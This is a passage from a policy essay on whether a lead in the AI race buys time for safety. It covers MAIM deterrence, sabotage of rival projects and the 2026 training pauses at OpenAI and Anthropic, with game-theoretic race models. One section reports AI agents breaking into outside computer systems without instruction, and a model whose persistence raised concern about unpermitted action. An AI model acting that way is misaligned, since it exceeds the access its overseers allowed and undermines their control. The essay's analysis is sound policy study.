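In her chapter of the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps nevertheless argues that a faster and more open race would shorten the most dangerous time, which is the long, uncertain period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments can easily misread each other. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because companies under competitive pressure already cut corners on safety and will do so with more dangerous systems. His case seems stronger for a race between governments, since a country that fears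 sabotage is unlikely to be open about its progress.

Katzke and Futerman don't think the race is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and mutual racing 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

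10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is greater than one in nine. With numbers like these, governments would need very little trust. But the numbers assume that racing alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. A government confident that it could win, control its AI and survive any retaliation would put a far higher value on racing alone, and would then be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

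### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of attack could keep the peace. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. When the paper came out, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers, so he had a commercial interest in AI policy.

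The paper arranges the rivals' possible methods as a ladder. Rivals would start by spying on developers' messages and devices. Next they could secretly sabotage the work, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. They would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by missile strikes. The highest steps are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

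Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this is already the situation, whether or not governments have noticed. They say a rival has two reasons to act. The leader might use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of its AI, which would also threaten everyone. Only the fear of domination comes from the commitment problem. A leader that could show it was working carefully would ease the fear that it would lose control, even if nobody believed its promises about how it would use its power.

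If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the threat of sabotage slows progress and gives researchers more time, which is what supporters want a lead to do. But it does so by preventing anyone from getting far ahead. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for might well put rivals at such a disadvantage.

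They don't expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. Governments would have to say clearly which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also have to build large data centres away from cities and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

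MAIM predicts that a leader who expects sabotage will slow down, whereas the Lowy Institute commentary says that it will sprint and that deterrence will not hold. Which is right depends largely on timing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a similar arrangement, which they call Threat of Sabotage. They point out that it is stable only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and respond to it before it gets out of reach:

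time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level that its rivals will tolerate. Suppose a country called Arden needs six months, and its rival Belmark needs three months to notice and one month to act. Belmark can stop Arden with two months to spare, so Arden has little reason to try. If using AI to do AI research then doubles Arden's speed, its breakout time falls to three months and Belmark acts a month too late. Arden now has a reason to try, and Belmark has a reason to attack before Arden starts. So recursive self-improvement could turn a stable standoff into an unstable one within months, even if neither side changes its policy.

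Better monitoring would help, as would dismantling some data centres and chip factories, because both sides would then need longer to break out. Even with such measures, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this regime as high, the same as for an American government race to superintelligence. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, lower than for the race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development, and they see the threat of sabotage mainly as a possible step towards such a halt.

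### Objections to MAIM

Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. A nuclear launch is a single event that everyone recognises, but AI improves gradually. The United States could add chips and train slightly better models month after month without ever giving China an obvious moment to respond. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects objections like this one and the answers to them, drawing partly on a reply by Hendrycks and a colleague. One answer is that vague threats can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew nothing would happen. China could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States what China will not tolerate.

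This is a reasonable answer if progress is slow. But if AI systems improve each other within weeks, there may be no time to send a warning, watch for a reaction and send a stronger one. Vagueness also makes it easier to cross a line by accident, which is presumably why the original paper called for governments to be clear.

China might also fail to see the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Good spies could tell Beijing what an American laboratory had built, but they would find it much harder to predict how a new kind of technology would change the balance of power.

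Another objection is that sabotage might not work, or might work only once. The defender learns from every attack, and Barnett and Scher worry that the rival could eventually run out of methods. Hendrycks and his co-authors say, however, that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so developers may not realise that a disappointing result was sabotage. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own AI with military work, which would make it harder to use that AI to dominate other countries.

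The leader could also hide its project underground or spread it over many sites. The MAIM paper says building underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during those years, and spies and hackers could still get in afterwards. This argument is less convincing for a project spread over many ordinary data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede that superintelligence projects would be harder to control if developers learned to train models across scattered sites or needed far fewer chips.

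The objection with the worst consequences is that the United States might refuse to back down. Delaney divides MAIM into three claims and gives his confidence in each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence | 70% |
| China would then sabotage or attack American AI, delaying it by at least six months | 60% |
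| The United States would back down and not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM describes events correctly. The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and the claims aren't really independent, because China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. But even if MAIM is plausible, it would be a dangerous way to slow AI down.

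Supporters and opponents of MAIM would also want different levels of security at American laboratories. Delaney points out that someone who wants MAIM to work should not make the laboratories completely secure, because China needs to see what they are doing and be able to interfere without using missiles, while someone who wants the United States to win a race should harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Barnett and Scher think security under MAIM would have to keep out terrorists but let in a major power's spies, which would be hard to arrange on purpose.

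### How China sees an American lead

This argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe, which Western writers on preventive attack mostly infer from theory. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap*, describes China's choice as either permanent subordination or military action. Its evidence from China is that Chinese strategists value "asymmetric strategic stability", in which China and the United States can each still hurt the other badly even though their arsenals differ in size.

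That is a view about nuclear weapons. It suggests that Beijing would be alarmed by an AI that threatened its deterrent, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman cite no Chinese official who has threatened an American AI project. They also note that China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent nuclear build-up has made some observers doubt this.

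Other evidence is mixed on whether China would see an American lead as a threat. Chinese military researchers' reaction to AlphaGo suggests that at least part of the armed forces treats American progress in AI as a security matter. But if Chan is right that China's planners care most about spreading AI through the economy, and Delaney is right about Chinese scepticism towards language models, many people in Beijing may see an American lead of a few months as an ordinary industrial gap that China can close, rather than a threat to the country's survival. That would make an attack less likely for now, but their view could change quickly if an American model did something that frightened them.

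No preventive attack on a frontier AI project is publicly known. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which showed that data centres have become military targets. But Iran was attacking an enemy's infrastructure, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. At least one published proposal, however, would have Washington consider preventive bombing of Chinese data centres if China came close to artificial general intelligence first.

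Governments have sabotaged other weapons programmes. Barnett and Scher list the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear research, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of the targets could retaliate on nearly the scale that China or the United States could. These cases show that governments will sabotage a programme they fear when they think they can get away with it. This fits the prediction that nuclear-armed rivals would prefer cheap and deniable methods.

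The lack of known attacks on AI projects is good evidence that nobody has yet fired missiles at one. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has secretly sabotaged one, since successful sabotage would look like a training run that went wrong.

China's visible response to the American lead has been to copy American models. A country that depends partly on another's models has a reason not to attack the laboratories that make them. Delaney makes the related point that China may see no need to attack if it expects to follow closely behind. Tighter security and stricter chip controls, if they worked, would weaken China's reason to hold back.

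## The case that a leader will not turn its lead into safety

If China does hold back, and nobody attacks the leading country or steals its models, that country's lead could last for years. But the people who run its AI companies would still have to choose to slow down, and they might never do it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, does not expect "whoever 'wins the race' to have much of a lead" or "to unilaterally slow down to reduce existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a permanent catastrophe on that scale. If this forecast is right, even a long lead would leave no safety margin, because the leader would not use it to slow down.

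Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed parts of their work, although no law required it. This is a small amount of evidence against the prediction.

### Why a leader might keep going

A leading company's closest competitor is usually in the same country. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

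A comment under that post, by RogerDearnaley, explains why a company that fears AI might still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose its managers think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping would then exchange the 80% for the 60%. Slowing down is a less drastic choice, and the same reasoning can be extended to it. Say that extra care would raise the company's own chance of success to 90%, but that a competitor would finish first with probability r. Slowing down is better only if

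0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.6 × r > 0.8

which requires r to be less than one in three. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could easily run a greater risk than that by pausing for half a year. The rival's managers may have the same flattering view of themselves, in which case both companies hurry and each believes that it is the responsible one. AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies do think like this, and see themselves as the lesser evil.

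The companies could agree to slow down together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to do this, but he notes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Amodei also thinks that a company in front can pull the others towards better practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have told them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in front, and that this makes other companies race too. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also raise standards. Amodei does say so, but he thinks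 the effect is weaker from there. Neither measures whether the good influence outweighs the extra speed.

Uncertainty about the size of the lead also discourages caution, because a prudent Arden has to plan for the shortest lead it might have. Its leaders would get more blame for waiting too long than for hurrying, since losing first place would be obvious, but nobody could point to the accident that a few more months of testing would have prevented.

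Having several rivals makes this worse. If each of four competitors has a 10% chance of being much closer than it looks, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them is close is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

The American think tank IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development. That would reduce the uncertainty, though it might also reveal that a rival is closer than expected. It would not reduce secrecy among American companies.

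The prospect of sales also pushes a leading company to release its models quickly. A new model earns the most while no competitor has anything as good, so the longer a company's lead, the more revenue it gives up by holding the model back. Armed forces have a similar reason to use a new model quickly. A model that finds flaws in software lets a country repair its own systems and break into other people's, but the advantage lasts only until its rivals have such a model too.

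A company could also take compute for safety research from its customers, without slowing its capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. If developing AI at full speed carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, most of it early on, would cut the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, it would fall to 14%. Under the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

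In this model, a leader can become considerably safer without giving up any of its lead. But customers pay for the chips, and even Larsen and Dean's slowed-down company gives them more compute. Gan's percentages also depend on an assumption about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured, and a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be terrible.

Finally, a company may think its lead is too short to be worth using for safety work. If making superintelligence safe takes five years and the lead is nine months, a company that pauses for nine months loses its lead without solving the problem. Its managers may prefer to stay ahead and hope that a solution emerges. This reasoning is sound only if nine months of safety work would achieve very little, and plans such as Greenblatt's depend on a few months being enough to achieve something useful.

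### What the companies did in 2026

People inside AI companies have described the competitive pressure they face. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), appeared with 1,171 signatures, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research and that society may need a way to gain time. It also says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment published with the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

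This is strong evidence for the critics, because some of the signatories are senior enough to order a slowdown and say that competition prevents it. But that claim is also convenient for executives, since it makes others responsible for the slowdown. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but doesn't ask any company to slow down in the meantime.

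It also does not explain what pacing would involve. IFP points out that the request could cover many policies. In November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) said that support for pacing was fragile and that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. A company can therefore support pacing without committing to much.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. According to IFP, Anthropic's own tests showed a faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August.

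His other reason was the behaviour of AI agents. During 2026, agents at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into outside computer systems without anyone telling them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He also puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so on his figures the United States could face serious danger before China reaches even the current level of American companies.

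He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not slow it down. Slower progress depended on the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

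OpenAI had already slowed down alone by then, pausing some of the training of its latest models on 18 August so that its monitoring and security could catch up. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports. AI 2040 did not expect the eventual winner to do this.

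In September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the halt it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about it acting without permission. Beaumont describes a delay, but the Otago Daily Times' headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), describes a cancellation.

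OpenAI took these steps after its own models had caused trouble in public. They show that a leading company will pause when something goes wrong. The plan for using a lead is more demanding, because the company has to slow down before an accident, based on tests or a general worry.

Anthropic's delay is closer to what the plan requires. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if necessary and had also paused the launch of new models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in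 new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". As a share of the American lead over China, using his own range of 6 to 12 months, it comes to

6 weeks ÷ 52 weeks ≈ 12%

6 weeks ÷ 26 weeks ≈ 23%

Compared with an American rival three months behind, it would be 46%. Anthropic has waited longer than this before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was.

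Some readers doubted that the new delay was a sacrifice. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its chips to later stages of training anyway. The announcement doesn't settle that, but evaluators working inside the company could. Investors were not alarmed by the delay. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, but it suggests either that caution hurts share prices less than the critics think or that investors expected this particular delay to cost very little.

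RogerDearnaley thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models, and that Anthropic felt able to slow down because those companies were falling behind. He adds that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. His explanation would support the case for a lead, but it is an outsider's guess about Anthropic's motives, and Amodei gave different reasons.

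### Why six weeks bought two or three days

Anthropic's delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones dangerous AI. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

The reason is that pretraining is only one part of the work. While it waits, Anthropic can go on testing better algorithms, improving the models it already has and using them for research. When the delayed run begins in January, it can use everything the researchers have learned since November, so the finished model may be better than the one it replaces. What the company mainly loses is the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Roughly,

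progress lost = length of the delay × share of research speed lost

Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then means losing about two and a half days of progress (42 × 0.06). The 6% is invented, but the example shows how a six-week delay can set research back by only a few days.

Three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so Anthropic has given up far less of its lead than the 23% suggests. Although the delay doesn't make dangerous AI arrive six weeks later, it may still be useful for the purpose Amodei gave, since the company's engineers get six weeks to improve security before there is a new model to steal.

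Rules that slow more of the research, or slow it for longer, provide more time. Amodei proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would restrict all capability research.

| Measure | What it slows | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
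| One six-week delay in pretraining | One stage in making one model | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Use of each new model in research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Use of each new model in research | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | Lifland |
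| 15% cap on compute for capability research | All capability research | About a year for the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period gains more than a single delay because it applies to every new model, so researchers are always working with slightly outdated AI. If that made them 15% slower for a year, they would lose about 55 days. The effect grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is probably why the table shows longer delays for white-collar work, a later milestone. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect in the long run. They would combine the two if politics allowed.

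The year that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap is consistent with the rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. A company that cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 64% to 15% would work at about √(15 ÷ 64), or 48%, of its previous speed, so a year's progress would take about two years.

All these estimates are uncertain, and the one for the 60 to 90-day period is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period at a single company would achieve even less worldwide, because a competitor without one could reach the same milestone on schedule. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is valuable mainly as a trial that other companies or Congress might copy.

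The critics were wrong if they meant that no leading company would slow down at all without an agreement. OpenAI stopped training its best models twice, and Anthropic delayed a model even though nothing had gone wrong. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and much of the companies' other research continued. That is about as much caution as one would expect from companies a few months apart. The prediction in AI 2040 is also about the winner near the end of the race, when the temptation to keep going would be strongest, and that prediction hasn't been tested yet.

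Under IFP's proposals, a government could get companies to use more of the lead for safety. IFP wants to lengthen the American lead with tighter chip controls and better protection against copying. It also wants the government to set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too risky, and to encourage companies that reach them to move people and compute into safety work or useful applications. If the thresholds applied to every American company, a cautious company would no longer lose its place to a careless American rival.

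### How much time safety needs

Even a leader that spent its whole lead on safety might not have enough time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland and his colleagues think making it very small would take many years of slower progress. They do not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence.

The two estimates are partly for different goals. Two years of work might cut the risk in half and still leave it far too high for Lifland. But Amodei also writes in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and on that point they do disagree. If Lifland is right, Anthropic may have to stop making more powerful models for years, so Amodei has a large commercial interest in the shorter estimate. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI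 could not be built safely. AI Futures Project has no models to sell, but it has campaigned for a slowdown and is known for its warnings.

Both estimates are longer than most of the leads that people describe. Amodei's one or two years is already more than a lead of 6 to 12 months, except where the longest lead meets the shortest need. The leader can stretch its lead if its rival slows down too. Take a nine-month lead and let the United States drop to half speed. The formula for extra time then gives the speed to which China would have to fall:

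China's speed = 0.5 + (0.5 × 9) ÷ extra months wanted

| Extra time wanted | China's speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% |
| 2 years | 69% |
| 5 years | 58% |

China might slow to 88% speed unintentionally because it would have less to copy, and might conceivably slow to 69%. Gaining five extra years would require China to slow down almost as much as the United States, which seems unlikely without an agreement.

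This is why Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States use its lead to resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He supports talks with China but relies on them much less than Lifland does. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions now.

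The two estimates differ because Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models. Amodei calls the models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Lifland doubts that such insights will be enough to make superintelligence safe in a year or two, even with AI doing much of the safety research, and he calls the companies' plans for using AI this way "nebulous". Neither measures how fast alignment is progressing, and it isn't obvious what they could measure. Researchers can test whether a remedy works on the next model, but not yet on a superintelligence.

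In Gan's model, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to any dangers current systems pose. A slowdown therefore helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

The pauses of 2026 are only weak evidence of how long that takes. During its 11-day halt, OpenAI tightened its security and barred its frontier models from the internet during training. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Sealing off a computer network is a familiar engineering problem, and 11 days were not enough to finish it. Making AI agents that would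 not try to get out is harder, so it will surely take more than weeks, but no one yet knows whether it will take two years or ten.

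## How much caution a lead buys in models of races

How cautious a leader is depends partly on what its rivals would do with the time its caution gives them. Game theorists have studied this with simple mathematical models in which each competitor chooses how careful to be, knowing that the others are choosing too. The models leave out a great deal, but they show which facts the case for a lead depends on.

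### Lead divided by enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

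A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team would mind the rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win by setting its own safety just below s − D, and it then expects a payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. So it will accept second place only if

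(1 − e)s ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without giving the other team a reason to undercut it, so it chooses

s = D / e, up to a maximum of 1

which is also the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader tried a level of 0.5, the trailing team could win with a level just under 0.3, and winning that way is worth far more to it than the 0.1 it expects from losing. The leader would then lower its own level to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.25. At that point the trailing team would gain nothing by going lower, because it would have to drop to 0.05 to win and it already expects 0.05 from losing.

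| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | None |

In this condition, halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The enmity is the trailing team's, so American caution depends on how much China would mind a safe American success, not on how Americans feel about China. If the United States could convince China that it would share the benefits, it could be more careful without extending its lead, but the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe.

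The model's units are abstract, but they convert into months. Suppose that dropping every precaution would save a team T months. A lead of L months is then a lead of L / T in the model, and the time that the leader spends on safety is

s × T = L / e

With a nine-month lead and enmity of 0.8, the leader can spend 11.25 months on safety. This is longer than the lead because the trailing team also wants to avoid a disaster and spends 2.25 months on safety itself. If enmity fell to 0.4, the leader could spend 22.5 months.

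Whether 11.25 months is enough depends on T, the time needed for complete safety. If T is one year, the leader reaches a safety level of 0.94 and the chance of disaster is 6%. If T is five years, the safety level is 0.19 and the chance of disaster is 81%.

### A rival at home

If a rival is L months behind and has enmity e, the leader can spend at most L / e months on safety before that rival finds it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A leader with several rivals faces one such limit for each, and can spend no more time on safety than the smallest of them.

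Let Arden's best laboratory be nine months ahead of Belmark, whose enmity is 0.8, and one month ahead of a second laboratory in Arden.

| Lead over Belmark | Enmity of the laboratory at home | Limit set by Belmark | Limit set at home | Time the leader spends on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.8 | 11.25 months | 1.25 months | 1.25 months |
| 18 months | 0.8 | 22.5 months | 1.25 months | 1.25 months |
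| 9 months | 0.2 | 11.25 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 9 months | 0.05 | 11.25 months | 20 months | 11.25 months |

If the leader has a hostile competitor at home, doubling the lead over Belmark gains it no time. The foreign lead starts to matter only when the home rival's enmity falls below about 0.09, meaning the rival barely minds losing. Companies competing for the same customers and investors are unlikely to be that indifferent, though it might be possible if the two laboratories merged, owned shares in each other, or faced a rule that stopped both from cutting corners.

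Armstrong and colleagues found a similar effect when they added teams with equal enmity, because in a larger field the second-best team is usually closer to the best. In one version of their model, with enmity of 0.8, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 59% to 79%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, shows a related effect, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts more of a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

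### When nobody is sure who is ahead

So far every team has known exactly how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when teams don't know even that. With two teams and enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| How widely capabilities vary | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
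|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| From 0 to 2 | None | 27% | 35% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that has no idea where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones cut corners. A lead doesn't in itself make a team careful in this case, because the team doesn't know it has one. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races.

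In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about who was ahead, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today evaluators publish detailed comparisons of American and Chinese models. According to this model of a race, such knowledge makes a long lead safer and a short one more dangerous.

In this first model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their measure of "decisiveness", m, sets how much a better score improves the chance of winning. If a team's score is k and its rival's is j, the team wins with probability

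1 / (1 + exp(−m × (k − j)))

where exp is the exponential function. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and nobody gains by cutting corners. At m = 6, a team that is 0.2 ahead wins about 77% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one from 2013.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge of capabilities reduces risk when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and increases it above that. They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and developers learn what they need to do to finish. If so, publishing who is ahead would help early in a race and do harm near the end, unless the lead was large.

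The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union boasted of a large arsenal that it didn't have, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles as fast as it could rather than giving up, and by 1961 it had 40 against the Soviet Union's 4. A country that thinks it is behind can be reckless even when it is ahead, so a lead adds little safety if the rival can't see it or doesn't believe in it.

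Secrecy also makes it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two AI firms, each firm sees what the other has built internally only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the arrangement build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

### Laggards who gamble

The 2013 model implies that a bigger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, each can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting is safer because a state that understands the technology better can get the same performance with less risk, but the other state may finish first.

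A state that is behind has only crude technology to deploy. Whether it uses it depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude version works. Stafford and colleagues found three situations when deploying cautiously carries little risk:

- If the product is very small, neither state deploys anything until it is completely safe.
- If it is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap.
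- If it is large, the laggard gambles at once. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie, because a laggard that caught up could get the same performance more safely.

A rival that is hopelessly far behind gives up. The worst lead for everyone is therefore one long enough to make the rival desperate but too short to make it stop trying. A Chinese laboratory might be in that position if it were six to nine months behind and had plenty of chips and a government that feared American dominance. In that case, a somewhat longer lead could make things worse, and it might take a much longer one to improve them.

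In the 2013 model, a leader with a big enough advantage is certain to win, whereas in the later model a laggard always has some chance of finishing first, however large the lead. The later model's assumption seems closer to AI research, where a lucky idea can be worth months of work.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which a safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. People who had fallen behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often, and people who were ahead chose it less. Players were also more likely to choose it just after their opponent had.

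This is suggestive at best. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher risk of setback or a player's own attitude to risk changed behaviour, and found no support for either. They looked at race position only afterwards, and its effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a country that loses control of its AI endangers everyone.

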